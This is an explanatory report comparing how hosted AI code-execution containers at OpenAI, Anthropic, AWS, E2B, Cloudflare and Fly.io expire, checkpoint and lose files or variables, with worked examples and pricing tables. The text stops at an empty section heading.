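# Ephemeral and persistent workspaces in hosted AI code execution

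## What is a hosted workspace, and what can survive in it?

A hosted workspace is the set of files, installed software and running programs that a language model can use when it executes code on a provider's servers. The workspace runs in a container, which is an isolated environment that shares a physical machine with many others, or on some services in a full virtual machine. Many services call either one a sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic offer containers with their models. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare, and specialist firms such as E2B, rent them to developers.

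Most containers are temporary. A provider may stop one after a few minutes without use and delete everything in it, or may keep it for weeks. For models that work on long tasks, a practical question is whether losing the workspace ever limited how long they could work, or whether something else stopped them first. The answer depends on what is lost, because much of what a model needs to continue a task was never in the container.

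### The execution loop

A language model only produces text. When it "uses a tool", it writes a request that other software must carry out. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's Responses API, the interface developers use to send work to the company's models. The service sends the model the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and instructions about the available tools. The model replies with one or more shell commands, which the service forwards to the container to run. The service then adds their output to the text the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer with no further commands. If a run fails, the model can read the error and rewrite the code, so the user gets a finished answer rather than what Breuss, in *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, calls a snippet to run.

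The software that runs this cycle is the harness. The provider supplies it for hosted tools; otherwise the developer does. Printed output takes up room in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model therefore caps the output of each command. If the output is longer than the cap, OpenAI's service returns the beginning and the end and marks the gap. A table with a million rows can be stored in the container while only a few of its lines appear in the conversation.

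There are two separate records of the work, usually stored on different machines. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running many AI agents on one server, describes this as the common design, in which a controller outside the container keeps the conversation and the history of actions while the container runs the commands. Deleting the container leaves the conversation intact. A developer asked about this in the OpenAI forum thread *Container ids referenced in Completions conversations are retained*. After removing a container, the developer could continue the conversation with its context in place, but got "not found" errors because the conversation still pointed to the missing container.

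### Five places where state can live

The conversation holds the user's instructions, the model's replies, the code the model wrote and its output. It lasts until the user or developer deletes it, or until the provider's deletion rule takes effect. For its API, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data*. The model can lose access to older text much earlier, when the conversation outgrows the context window and the harness replaces that text with something shorter (compaction).

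Interpreter state is whatever a running program holds in memory, including variables, imported libraries and functions. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (2026) explains that Python keeps a global dictionary that maps each name to an object in memory. That dictionary is lost when the Python process ends, which may happen long before the container ends. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents an August 2025 version in which the model writes a Python file and runs it with a shell command, so the script's variables are lost when it finishes. Versions from January 2026 onwards can keep the interpreter's variables between requests if the developer reuses the container and turns on a feature that lets code inside it call other tools. A program can also save its variables to disk. *Kishu* (2024), a checkpointing system for computational notebooks, lists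 existing tools for this, some of which save single variables and some a whole session.

Files on disk outlast the program that wrote them, but they are lost when the provider discards the disk. On some services, that happens every time the container stops. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, a stopped container loses all its files, and the next request starts a clean one. The model can also lose access to files even if the old container hasn't expired. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer passes back the old one's identifier, so a developer who forgets it in the middle of a long turn leaves the model without the earlier files.

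Installed software is stored on the same disk as the other files and is lost with them, but it is easier to replace. Libraries in the provider's standard disk image are included in every new container, and a package that the model added can be downloaded again if the container can reach a download server. Many of these containers lack internet access, however. Anthropic's code execution containers have none, and OpenAI's hosted shell containers have none by default, although OpenAI allows outbound connections by default in the sandboxes of its Agents API.

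Finally, there are stores outside the container, such as a code repository, a database or the provider's own file storage. Whatever happens to the container, their contents remain until the owner deletes them or they are removed under the store's own rules. Work reaches these stores only if a person or program moves it there. In Anthropic's tool, each shell command gets an empty output directory, and the service copies any files the command leaves at the top level of that directory into separate storage, where they stay until someone deletes them. A chart saved anywhere else stays in the container and is lost when the container is deleted.

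Restoring one of these places does not restore the others. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Planarian*, their paper on a system for undoing AI agents' actions. An agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the earlier local files reverts the report but not the database. Rewinding the conversation would not undo the database update either.

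### Three clocks, and data retention

An execution timeout is the longest that one command or code cell may run. The timer starts with the command and, if it runs out, stops only that command. As of October 2026, Anthropic allows 90 seconds for each Python cell run through the newer interpreter feature. A cell that exceeds the limit returns a result with an error status, and the model can try again with a smaller piece of work.

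An idle timeout is how long a container can go unused before the provider stops or deletes it. Each use resets the timer, but what counts as use varies. For OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, even retrieving the container's details or adding a file resets it.

Providers have a good reason to set such a limit, since an idle container still occupies memory. Zhang and colleagues recorded a software-repair agent whose container peaked at 469 MB during a burst of work and still used roughly 150 MB while the agent waited for the model's next reply. They also found that keeping containers between actions was faster than tearing them down when the machine ran a single task, but with twenty tasks at once, the idle containers took up so much memory that the advantage disappeared.

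An absolute lifetime is the longest a container can exist after its creation, however busy it is. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* describes both limits for a service that runs whole agents. Each call to a session resets the idle timer, while the lifetime timer starts when AWS creates the virtual machine and cannot be reset. On a long task, a model that issues a command every minute will never reach the idle timeout, but it will eventually reach the absolute lifetime. A user who leaves for lunch may reach the idle timeout first.

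The names that products give their time limits do not reliably show whether a limit is an idle timeout or an absolute lifetime. AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession*, the technical reference for a related service, describes a "session timeout" setting that ends the session "regardless of ongoing activity", which makes it an absolute lifetime. An older version of the reference said the same setting ended the session "if there is no activity", which is an idle timeout. A developer who relied on the older wording would expect a session to stay open while it was in use.

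Data retention, the period for which a provider keeps data on its own systems, is separate from all three clocks. According to AWS's *Session management*, a Code Interpreter session ends after 15 minutes by default, while the retention policy for session data is 30 days. AWS does not specify there which data the 30 days cover, but the model cannot return to a terminated session. Anthropic's periods are easy to confuse because the same number appears in all three. A container expires 30 days after its creation, Anthropic retains container data for up to 30 days, and it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Only the container's expiry determines how long a model can keep using the workspace.

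### A CSV file, 25 minutes later

Suppose a user uploads a CSV file (a plain-text table) of sales figures. The model loads the file, removes duplicate rows, fixes the dates, and keeps the cleaned table in a variable called `sales`. It then installs an extra plotting package, draws a chart, and saves it as an image. The user leaves and returns 25 minutes later with a follow-up question.

The package step needs access to a package server, so it would fail in Anthropic's API container. It may work in other containers, even ones that block general browsing. In September 2025, for example, Simon Willison found that a container Claude was using blocked ordinary websites such as Google but let Python's installer fetch a package from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

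What the model finds on the user's return depends on what the provider did in the meantime:

| | Container still live | Only the disk saved | Container deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with the cleaning code | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Cleaned table in `sales` | Remains, if the interpreter kept running | Lost | Lost |
| CSV file in the container | Remains | Remains | Lost |
| Chart image | Remains | Remains | Lost, unless someone copied it out |
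| Extra package | Remains | Remains, but needs importing again | Lost |
| User's own copy of the CSV | Remains | Remains | Remains |

If the container is still live, the model can answer at once, using `sales` as it stands.

If the provider saved only the disk, the container restarts much as a laptop does after its battery dies. E2B offers this as an option. Resuming reboots the container from its disk, so files survive but running programs do not. The chart and the package are still there, but `sales` is gone. The model can't tell this from the conversation, which still contains the successful command that created the variable. Guo and colleagues describe the same hazard in restored environments, where a history of tool calls can describe effects that no longer exist. In the CSV case the damage is small. When the model refers to `sales`, Python reports that the name is undefined, and the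 model runs the cleaning code again.

OpenAI's Code Interpreter would delete the user's workspace, since its containers expired after 20 minutes without use as of October 2026. Nobody can recover the deleted data, but the conversation still holds the cleaning code and the user still has the original file. Once the user uploads the file again, the model can rebuild the table, reinstall the package and redraw the chart, perhaps in less than a minute.

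Losing a workspace therefore often means losing time, and more of it as the work grows. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on software-repair tasks, returning to an earlier point took 14.2 seconds with a method that saved an agent's files but none of its running programs. Copying the files took 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and rerunning its earlier actions. If those actions had included a six-hour calculation with no saved result, the rerun would have taken six hours more. Some things cannot be rebuilt at all, such as a random sample drawn without a recorded seed or data from a web page that has since changed.

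### Ephemeral and persistent

An ephemeral workspace is one whose contents the provider discards after a session, a task or a period of disuse. A persistent workspace is one whose contents the model can use again in later turns, sessions or tasks. A workspace can be ephemeral for one kind of state and persistent for another. For example, a container restored from disk keeps its files but loses its variables, as the middle column of the table shows.

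OpenAI has described its containers as both persistent and ephemeral. Xu and colleagues write that the hosted container provides "persistent runtime context", while OpenAI urges developers in its Code Interpreter documentation to "treat containers as ephemeral". Both descriptions are fair, because the container persists from one command to the next and usually from one turn to the next, but not through an hour or two of inactivity.

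A single setting can determine whether a workspace is deleted or mostly preserved. When an E2B container reaches its timeout, E2B kills it by default, and everything in it is lost. If the developer chooses to pause it instead, E2B saves both the disk and the memory and keeps the paused container indefinitely. In the CSV example, `sales` would still be there a month later. However, network connections to the outside drop at the pause, and the programs using them have to reconnect.

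The saved parts of a workspace have to match, so more persistence is not automatically better. Dong and colleagues describe how, when a system returns the files to an earlier state but leaves the programs running, the programs go on relying on file contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring the memory without the files causes the reverse problem, leaving the programs in an earlier state than the files.

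Zhang and colleagues ask when it is safe to discard a container in the middle of a task. Their system does so only between actions, after checking that the last action saved its files to durable storage and left nothing the task needs only in a running program or open connection. When these conditions hold, the agent can lose its container repeatedly during a task and still resume where it left off, but it must wait each time for the container to be rebuilt.

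## When did hosted workspaces expire, and what was lost?

OpenAI has usually deleted its containers after a set time, whether or not anyone had saved the work in them. The rules have changed several times since 2023, and what a user lost depended as much on the product as on the length of the time limit.

### ChatGPT Code Interpreter

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023 as one of two ChatGPT plugins that it hosted itself, and released it to paying subscribers that July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). In its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI promised "some ephemeral disk space" and a Python session that would last for the length of a chat, "with an upper-bound timeout", but did not specify the timeout's length.

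Users soon got the model to print its system prompt, the hidden instructions OpenAI places before each conversation. *awesome-chatgpt-code-interpreter-experiments* (SkalskiP, 2023), a collection of tricks for the tool, reproduces a prompt dated 12 July 2023. It describes a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment", in which code from successive messages ran in the same Python process, so variables defined in one message were available in the next. Code timed out after 120 seconds. The model could "save and persist user files" in the folder `/mnt/data`, and the session had no internet access.

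An extracted prompt is only what a model printed, and OpenAI could change it at any time. A later copy posted by BytefishMedium, last active in February 2024, has almost the same wording but gives 60 seconds. Both figures are execution timeouts. A model can often get around them by splitting a long calculation into shorter pieces and saving the intermediate results in variables or files. Much of the rest of the description no longer applied by January 2026, but Willison found ChatGPT still using `/mnt/data`, where it was running shell commands and installing packages.

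Files said to "persist" in that folder lasted only as long as the session. SkalskiP warned that when the environment died, users lost everything and their download links stopped working. The collection advises users to keep asking the model to check that its imports and variables still exist, since they were "constantly disappearing".

When a session ended, ChatGPT displayed a notice that users could continue the conversation, but "previous files, links, and code blocks below may not work as ...". Users copied the notice into a forum thread titled *This gpt-4 Code Interpreter beta has timed out*. One user, who was working in an airport and switching between a laptop and a phone, reported seeing it five to ten times. After uploading the same data files repeatedly, the user reached the message cap for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and asked OpenAI to publish the conditions that triggered a timeout.

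Users' estimates of those conditions differed. Landon, in *Assistants Code Intepreter API*, assumed that a ChatGPT session lasted about 15 minutes, while a user in another thread on OpenAI's forum said about an hour. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security researcher's post about the tool, called the timing unclear and added that users had no way to reset the container. These are impressions from ordinary use, and the limit may well have changed between them.

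### One hour in the Assistants API

Developers could add the same kind of tool to their own products through the Assistants API, which OpenAI shut down on 26 August 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A session cost $0.03 and was active for one hour by default, according to OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter*. Two people using the tool at the same time in separate conversations would need two sessions. OpenAI describes the hour as the period the fee covers and does not specify whether further use extended it.

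Finished files were fairly safe under this arrangement. When the model produced a chart or a table, OpenAI gave it an ID in the Files API, its general file store, and the developer could download it from there even after the container expired. The model's reply might contain a link beginning with `sandbox:/mnt/data`, which a web browser could not open because it pointed to a location inside the container. A note attached to the reply carried the file's ID, which the developer's program could use to create a working link. Variables and any intermediate files that the model had not presented to the user were lost when the container expired.

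### The 20-minute container

The Responses API, which replaced the Assistants API, made the container an object with its own ID that a developer can create, inspect and delete. The container expires after 20 minutes without use, a rule OpenAI still gave for Code Interpreter in November 2026. This limit is shorter than the earlier one-hour limit, but it counts only idle time, so a container in regular use can easily last more than an hour.

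On 10 February 2026 OpenAI launched a second tool, hosted shell, which runs commands in the same kind of container and isn't limited to Python. OpenAI's examples set the container to expire 20 minutes after its last activity. The setting is easy to misread because the field is called `minutes`, but OpenAI's technical reference, *Containers*, describes its value as a number of seconds.

The forum thread *Container ids referenced in Completions conversations are retained* includes a contributor's sketch of expiry in practice. A user asks the model to create a Python list of ten random numbers, called `my_randoms`, and report the first two. The model answers 33 and 38. After the container expires, the user returns and asks for ten more numbers.

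By then OpenAI has discarded the container's files and memory. When the developer's application sends the new question to the Responses API with the old container's ID, the call fails, much as it did for the developer mentioned earlier who had deleted a container.

The application may send the old ID without the developer intending it. The Responses API lets a developer continue a conversation by naming the previous response, and the stored conversation can still refer to the missing container. OpenAI says its automatic mode reuses a container from the conversation if it is still active and otherwise creates a new one, but users in the thread reported errors after expiry. A new container would not restore the list anyway, because it starts without the old one's contents.

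After a container expires, the developer can still view a snapshot of its metadata, including its name, status, memory size, and the times of its creation and last activity. That is enough to work out what went wrong and create a replacement of the same size, but OpenAI does not let anyone reactivate the old container.

Links to files break when the container expires. In the Responses API, a file that the model makes stays in the container, and the model's reply cites it by container ID, file ID and filename. The developer has to download the file from that container. After expiry, the citation remains in the conversation, but the file is gone. A chart that would have been safe in the Assistants API is therefore lost unless someone downloads it before the container expires.

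To carry on, the developer creates a new container, chooses its memory size again, uploads the input files and replaces the old ID. Contributors to the thread also recommend sending the earlier conversation as fresh input instead of continuing from the stored response, which removes the reference to the expired container. They suggest adding a message telling the model that its files and variables are gone, so that it doesn't try to use them.

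The contributor who sketched the example doubted that any of this could restore the old state, because a model given the same requests might write different code the second time. The model can avoid this problem by rerunning the original code from the conversation, as with the sales figures earlier. In this example, the user had asked for a list literal, so the model typed all ten numbers into its code, where they can still be read. If the code had called Python's random number generator without a recorded seed, the eight numbers that the model never reported would be lost.

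### Polling to keep a container alive

OpenAI's 20-minute timer counts from the last activity, so a developer can postpone expiry by accessing the container. In *What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, a developer describes a program that requests the container's details from the API every five minutes. Each request resets the timer without running the model or any code. One request every 19 minutes would be enough.

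The developer found that this worked for a while, but containers still seemed to expire eventually, "possibly around 24 hours" later. If that is right, containers also have an absolute lifetime, which OpenAI does not mention in its account of expiry for Code Interpreter. But this is a single tentative report, and a crash or routine maintenance might look the same from outside. Another user suggested having a cheap model run a trivial script every ten minutes, as a more reliable sign of use than a lookup. The first developer wasn't sure this would make containers last any longer.

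The idle timeout was mostly an inconvenience for an application with a polling program. It affected developers who did not know about it and users who stayed away longer than the developer was willing to keep the container open.

### Who pays for an idle container?

Until the end of March 2026, OpenAI charged a single fee per container, no matter how long it stayed open. The fee ranged from $0.03 for the default 1 GB of memory to $1.92 for 64 GB. The complaints at the time were about containers that nobody had used.

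In a forum thread titled *Responses API* (2025), a developer reported that the automatic mode created a container before the model had decided whether to run any code. If the model ran none, the response did not include the container's ID, so the next request could not reuse it and created another. The developer demonstrated this by asking for two one-sentence stories with each of the three available ways to continue a conversation. The stories did not need Python, but each method created two containers, six in all. The developer wrote that under the Assistants API, a session had begun only when the model ran code.

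Code Interpreter charges made up 55% of the total cost of one of the developer's projects. A user of Microsoft's Azure version of the service saw the same behaviour. *Horrible Code Interpreter Bug* recommends creating one container manually and passing its ID with every request, so that developers at least pay for a container their application can reuse. A later reply in the first thread announced a fix that would stop OpenAI charging for unused containers.

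OpenAI then began to charge for time, announcing in *API Pricing* that from 31 March 2026 the same prices would cover 20 minutes of a container's life instead of all of it. In an email that a developer copied into the forum thread *Responses API Container Duration Metrics*, OpenAI justified the change by pointing to what containers could now do, such as install libraries over the internet and run several programming languages. Someone replying in the thread suspected instead that OpenAI had noticed developers keeping their containers from expiring and had "found a way to bill for that". OpenAI's email does not mention polling, though the new pricing did raise costs most for developers who polled.

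On 2 June 2026 OpenAI moved "eligible" sessions to billing by the minute, at the same underlying rate and with a minimum of five minutes. Its price list in November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, still quoted the 20-minute prices and gave the per-minute rule in a note. For a 1 GB container the three rules work out like this, if polling could really keep one open for a month:

| Billing rule | Open for 5 minutes | Open for 1 hour | Open for 30 days |
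|---|---|---|---|
| Per container, until 31 March 2026 | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Per 20 minutes, from 31 March 2026 | $0.03 | $0.09 | $64.80 |
| Per minute, from 2 June 2026 | $0.0075 | $0.09 | $64.80 |

A 64 GB container open for the same 30 days would cost $4,147.20. The monthly figure of $64.80 comes from the forum thread, where one developer had already decided to stop sharing containers between jobs and to fit each job into a single 20-minute slot. Another had run up a $50 bill just by testing the part of the API that manages containers.

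### OpenAI takes over the polling

OpenAI handles idle time differently in its Agents API. The service, in public beta since 10 September 2026, runs whole agents, and each session can have a sandbox on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI itself sends keep-alive signals to a connected sandbox, including between turns, and may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or signals. Developers cannot change this limit. At first they paid for idle time between turns, but since 9 October 2026 OpenAI has charged for the sandbox only while the agent is working on a turn.

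The Agents API also addresses the broken links. When a turn ends, OpenAI publishes a separate copy of every file in a designated output folder. According to OpenAI's *Files and artifacts*, developers can download these copies after the sandbox has expired, but they should do so before deleting the session. Files outside the output folder can still be lost, and after an expiry developers have to start a new session and supply the inputs again. None of this applies to the Responses API container, which kept its 20-minute rule.

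### A tool with little to lose

The code execution tool in Google's Gemini API works in a similar loop. According to Google's *Code execution*, the model writes Python, reads the result and tries again until it reaches a final answer. The workspace is much more limited, at least in the version Google sells through its cloud service. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* stated in August 2025 that code could run for at most 30 seconds and that the tool did not support reading or writing files. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Code execution* lists a fixed set of libraries that developers cannot add to.

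The 30 seconds are an execution timeout, so they should be compared with the 120 seconds in OpenAI's 2023 system prompt rather than the 20 minutes after which a container expires. In the earlier sales example, this tool could not have opened the CSV file or installed the plotting package. Its results have to be returned in the model's reply, where they last as long as the conversation. Expiry hardly matters because there are no files to lose. The model is limited instead by how long each step can run, so a calculation that takes a minute has to be split up or run somewhere else.

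### Why were the lifetimes so short?

OpenAI has said more about why it isolates containers than about why it deletes them so soon. The main concern in its 2023 announcement was that code written by a model might have unintended effects in the real world, so OpenAI ran the code in a sandbox without internet access and with "resource limits on each session". A time limit would fit that description, but OpenAI did not say that this was its purpose.

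The documentation for hosted shell comes closer to explaining why containers expire when they do. OpenAI commits there to deleting container data at expiry and refers developers to its data retention rules. That explains why deletion is complete but not its timing, since OpenAI could make the same promise for a container that lasted two days. Xu and colleagues described the containers' design at length in March 2026 but did not discuss how long containers last.

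Two forum users offered explanations, though neither claimed inside knowledge. In *This gpt-4 Code Interpreter beta has timed out*, one assumed that OpenAI had to recycle the machines for other people. In the thread about hour-long sessions, the other argued that longer sessions might pose security risks and would cause problems for a company handling "hundreds of millions" of queries per second, a figure that is surely exaggerated.

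Cost is still a reasonable guess, because Zhang and colleagues found that idle containers hold memory, and a provider with very many users would have to pay for all of it. OpenAI's prices since March 2026 also rise with memory and time. But cost alone can't explain a fixed 20-minute limit once developers are paying by the minute. OpenAI now keeps its Agents API sandboxes alive between turns at no charge, and its changelog gives no reason for treating the two kinds of container so differently.

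## How do services keep a container alive or bring it back?

The polling programs kept containers alive by making them look busy, which tied up memory the whole time. Providers can also let a model return to its work by sending a new request to a container that is still running, saving a copy of its disk, saving its memory as well, or putting a machine to sleep and waking it when needed. Anthropic's code execution tool began by reusing running containers, the simplest of these methods, and later added checkpoints. Its containers lasted an hour in May 2025 and now last 30 days.

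### Reusing a running container

When Claude, Anthropic's model, runs code through the API, the response includes the container's ID. If the developer's program sends that ID with the next request, Anthropic runs the new commands in the same container, so nobody has to copy or rebuild anything. The ID works only within the division of the customer's account that created the container. Anthropic calls this division a workspace, a different sense of the word from the one used in this report.

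Reusing a container preserves whatever it still holds, though the model may not be able to access all of it. Anthropic described reuse in the original tool as a way to "maintain created files between requests" but did not promise that variables would persist.

When Anthropic launched the tool on 22 May 2025, containers expired one hour after creation. Activity did not extend the hour, so polling would not have kept a container alive, and a model that worked for 70 minutes without a break would have lost its files. Each response gave the expiry time in `expires_at`, and requests that arrived after that time got a `container_expired` error.

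Reuse also requires the model to keep track of which machine it is using. Some developers give Claude a shell on their own computers alongside Anthropic's container. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes picks the wrong tool or acts as if the two machines shared files and variables, and suggests telling Claude that they don't. Developers can set this up by accident, because Anthropic's current web search tool turns on code execution automatically.

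### From one hour to 30 days

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* do not mention container expiry, so the longer lifetime has to be dated from old copies of the documentation. The notes do record the launch in May 2025 and a second version on 2 September 2025, which added shell commands and direct file editing.

In an Indonesian translation from 14 September 2025, which covers the second version, Anthropic still gave the lifetime as one hour. In an English copy from 28 October, Anthropic gave it as 30 days. The change probably came between those dates, or a little earlier if the translation lagged behind the original. The October copy may also be older than its date, because its list of supported models omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September.

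The container's lifetime rose from one hour to 30 days, while its memory, disk space and hourly price stayed the same. Anthropic did not explain in the October documentation what happened to a container that sat unused for most of the 30 days.

Claude's containers expired after about 4.5 minutes of inactivity, according to the January 2026 documentation for LiteLLM, a library that gives developers one interface to many companies' models. That seems to contradict the 30-day figure, but both may have had some basis.

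As of 24 August 2026, Anthropic said that it checkpoints a container after about five minutes without use, saving a copy from which the container can resume. If a request with the container's ID arrives within 30 days of the container's creation, Anthropic restores the container. After 30 days, the container is permanently gone, and any request with its ID fails.

A copy from 13 June 2026 includes the 30-day rule but doesn't mention checkpoints. Anthropic may have introduced checkpoints that summer, or may have used them for months before documenting them. LiteLLM's figure is some evidence for the second possibility, since it suggests something already happened to idle containers after about five minutes.

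The figure may also have come from `expires_at`. Anthropic now warns that this field shows an earlier expiry time that moves forward with use, not the 30-day limit. A program that relied on the field would stop using a container that Anthropic could still restore.

### What a checkpoint saves

To checkpoint only the disk, a provider copies the container's files, or just those that differ from its standard disk image, and then shuts the container down. To restore it, the provider starts a new container from the copy. As in the sales example, files and installed packages survive but variables do not.

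A model can reduce that loss by keeping its working data in files. Xu and colleagues recommend storing structured data in SQLite, a database stored in an ordinary file, so that the model can fetch the few rows it needs without reading a whole spreadsheet into its context window. Keeping the data in a file would also protect it if a service saved the disk and discarded the memory.

To make a checkpoint that includes memory, the provider pauses every program so that nothing changes during the copy, then saves the memory and the disk. When the provider restores the checkpoint, the programs continue from where they stopped, with their variables and any half-finished calculations intact. Including memory can make the checkpoint much larger. Anthropic's containers had 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space in November 2026, so saving both in full could take twice as much storage as saving the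 disk alone.

Anthropic does not specify which kind of checkpoint it makes. Its documentation implies that Python variables can survive one, because Anthropic promises to keep them across requests that reuse a container (with the right settings) and counts a restored container as reused. But it does not directly address variables left unused for more than five minutes, so it would be safer to have the model write important results to a file.

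Checkpoints make a 30-day lifetime much cheaper to offer, because the provider still has to store the saved copy but can give the container's memory and processor to someone else. Customers should also pay less, since Anthropic charges for execution time and a checkpointed container isn't executing anything.

Anthropic's price has stayed at $0.05 per hour for each container. At launch, each organisation received 50 free hours a day. By June 2026 the allowance was 1,550 hours a month, which equals 50 hours a day over a 31-day month and is enough to run two containers continuously. Without the allowance, running a container for 30 days would cost $36, compared with $64.80 for OpenAI's smallest container.

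Anthropic bills for at least five minutes of execution time. If a request includes files, it bills for the container even when the model runs no code, because it loads the files in advance.

### Variables that last between requests

On Anthropic's service, persistent variables depend on programmatic tool calling, a feature that lets code inside the container call a developer's own tools. Anthropic released it in beta on 24 November 2025.

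Suppose Claude writes a loop that looks up 20 customers in a company's database and adds up their orders. Anthropic's container can't reach the database, so the code pauses at the first lookup and the API sends the query to the developer's program. That program runs the query and returns the result in a new request, and the loop continues with the second customer. During each pause, the running total and the loop's position exist only in the interpreter's memory, so if the interpreter closed, the loop would have to start again.

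This probably explains why Anthropic rejects requests that leave out the container ID while a tool call is waiting for its result. Normally, a developer who leaves out the ID gets a new container.

The tool version that keeps variables between requests has the date 20 January 2026 in its name, and Anthropic added support for it to its programming libraries on 18 June. Whether variables persist also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts the newer versions of the tool, but its variables do not persist because it can't use programmatic tool calling.

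Anthropic released another version on 11 June 2026 that runs code the same way and differs only in the tool's description, which now includes the 90-second limit on each Python cell. Claude can therefore split up a long calculation before starting it. Previously, it might have discovered the limit only by exceeding it.

### Two requests, an hour apart

Anthropic has used the same example of container reuse since 2025. In the first request, the developer asks Claude to save a random number to the file `/tmp/number.txt`. In the second, the developer passes back the container's ID and asks Claude to read the number and calculate its square.

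The second request contains only the new question, without the earlier conversation. Even if Claude mentioned the number in its first answer, it can now get that number only from the file.

Suppose the developer sends the first request at 10:00 and the second just after 11:00. Under the rules of May 2025, Anthropic deletes the container at 11:00 and the second request fails. The developer can resend it without the container ID, but Claude then starts in an empty container and finds no file. Running the first request again would produce a different random number. The original survives only if Claude stated it in the first response and the developer kept that response.

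Under the August 2026 rules, Anthropic checkpoints the container a little after 10:05. When the second request arrives, Anthropic restores the container, and Claude reads the file and squares the number. The result would be the same if the developer had waited four weeks to send the second request.

If Claude had kept the number in a Python variable, whether it survived would depend on the tool version. With the August 2025 version, the variable disappears when the script finishes, perhaps a second after 10:00. With the 2026 versions and programmatic tool calling, it should still be there at 11:00 if Anthropic's checkpoints include interpreter state.

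A conversation can now expire before its container does. Since 2 November 2026, Anthropic has offered to store conversations on its servers so that developers need to send only new messages. A stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. A developer who relied on this feature and returned at 11:00 could recover the container but would need another copy of the messages.

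### OpenAI's "persistent runtime context"

On OpenAI's service, the container in this example would have expired permanently at about 10:20. Judging by the sample settings in OpenAI's *Create container*, the same expiry rule applies to the hosted shell containers that Xu and colleagues said in March 2026 have "persistent runtime context".

The description is more accurate while the model is working. For example, hosted shell can run a web server, which has to stay up while the model sends it test requests. The model can also issue several commands at once, and OpenAI runs them in parallel in separate sessions. As output arrives, the model can decide whether to wait for more or move on.

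Xu and colleagues present the container as one part of a system for long tasks. Another part, compaction, can keep a task going after the context window fills up, but it does not save the container.

OpenAI automatically replaces skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that a developer stores with OpenAI for the model to use. It copies the relevant skills into the container before each prompt reaches the model, so a new container receives them again, but not anything the model made in the old one.

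### Sessions in Claude Managed Agents

With Claude Managed Agents, launched in beta on 8 April 2026, Anthropic supplies the harness as well as the container. Developers work with sessions, so they do not have to pass a container ID between requests.

According to *Managed Agents*, a third-party copy of a guide to the service, a session can switch between running and idle many times before it terminates. Each session has a conversation, a container, and any files or repositories the service loads into the container at the start.

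A session can go idle because it has run out of time or because it has reached a spending limit. Developers have been able to set a spending limit since 7 August 2026. A session that reaches it pauses before making any more requests to the model, and resumes if the developer raises or removes the limit.

Files matter more in this service because they may hold the only full copy of a tool's output. Since 19 May 2026, the service has saved any tool output longer than 100,000 characters to a file in the container and given the model a shortened preview with the file's location. If the container disappeared, the conversation would still contain the preview, but the model could not open the full output.

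Anthropic does not give a lifetime for these containers in its release notes, so a session's ability to resume does not establish how long its files last. Memory stores, which Anthropic added on 23 April, are a more definite way to keep information. They hold notes outside the container for an agent to use in later sessions. For customers who run the containers on their own machines, Anthropic's software has been able since 19 August to download a memory store into the container and copy the agent's changes back to the store.

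### Machines that sleep and wake

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, offers Linux machines with durable disks, called Sprites. Fly.io puts a Sprite to sleep when nobody is using it, and the next request wakes it. The files and installed software are still on the disk, so the user can treat the Sprite as one computer that is sometimes off.

Sprites also have checkpoints, but these serve a different purpose from Anthropic's. They let the user return to an earlier state after a mistake, such as an agent installing a package that breaks everything else. The disk survives sleep without a checkpoint.

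Cloudflare's containers come back with a clean disk, though they can look similar from the outside. To keep any work, the developer has to save it elsewhere before the container stops and load it again afterwards.

This can be harder to notice than an expired container on Anthropic's service, where a request with an old ID returns an error. A request to a stopped Cloudflare container may succeed, and the problem may not show up until the model looks for a file that no longer exists.

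### Time limits compared

The table lists the limits for the services discussed so far. "None stated" means that the provider's documentation does not mention such a limit, though one may still exist.

| Service and date | Idle timeout | Absolute lifetime | What the model can get back afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic code execution, May 2025 | None stated | 1 hour | Nothing |
| Anthropic code execution, October 2025 | None stated | 30 days | Nothing |
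| Anthropic code execution, November 2026 | About 5 minutes, then a checkpoint | 30 days | Files until day 30; apparently also variables, with the newer tool versions |
| OpenAI Code Interpreter, November 2026 | 20 minutes | None stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI hosted shell, 2026 | 20 minutes in OpenAI's examples | None stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI Agents API, October 2026 | 1 hour without activity or keep-alive signals | None stated | Copies of files from the output folder |
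| AWS Code Interpreter, 2026 | None stated | 15 minutes by default | Nothing |
| E2B with pausing turned on, 2026 | Pauses at its timeout | None while paused | Files and memory, or files only |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Stops when idle | None stated | Nothing, unless the developer saved it elsewhere |

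## How do repositories, uploads and cached environments outlive a container?

Cloudflare leaves developers to save their own files before a container stops, but services that write software for their users have built-in ways to save work. When someone gives a task to OpenAI's coding agent Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, the provider normally starts a clean machine and later discards it. The next machine gets what it needs from elsewhere.

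Source code, data files and other inputs are stored outside the container, and the service copies them into each new one. The packages and tools a project needs can come from an environment cache, a saved disk image from which many sessions start. Unlike a checkpoint, the cache holds only this setup and no unfinished work. Outputs survive only if the model, the service or the user moves them out before the container is deleted.

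### Code goes through the repository

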